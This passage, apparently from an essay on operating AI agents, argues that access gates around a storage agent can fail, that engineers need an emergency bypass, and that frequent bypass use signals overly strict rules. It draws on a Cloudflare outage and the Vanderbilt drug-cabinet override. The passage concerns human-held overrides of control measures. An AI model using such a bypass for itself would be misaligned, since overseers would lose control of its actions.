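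Each gate is also another program that can fail. If the program that issues credentials stops working, the storage agent should stop too, but engineers may need the same credentials to repair the fault, as Cloudflare's staff found in November 2025. The company running the agent therefore needs an emergency way to bypass its own controls. The drug cabinet at Vanderbilt had one, and by Vaught's account nurses used it every day. The company should count how often its engineers use the bypass, because frequent use suggests that the ordinary rules are blocking work they should allow.
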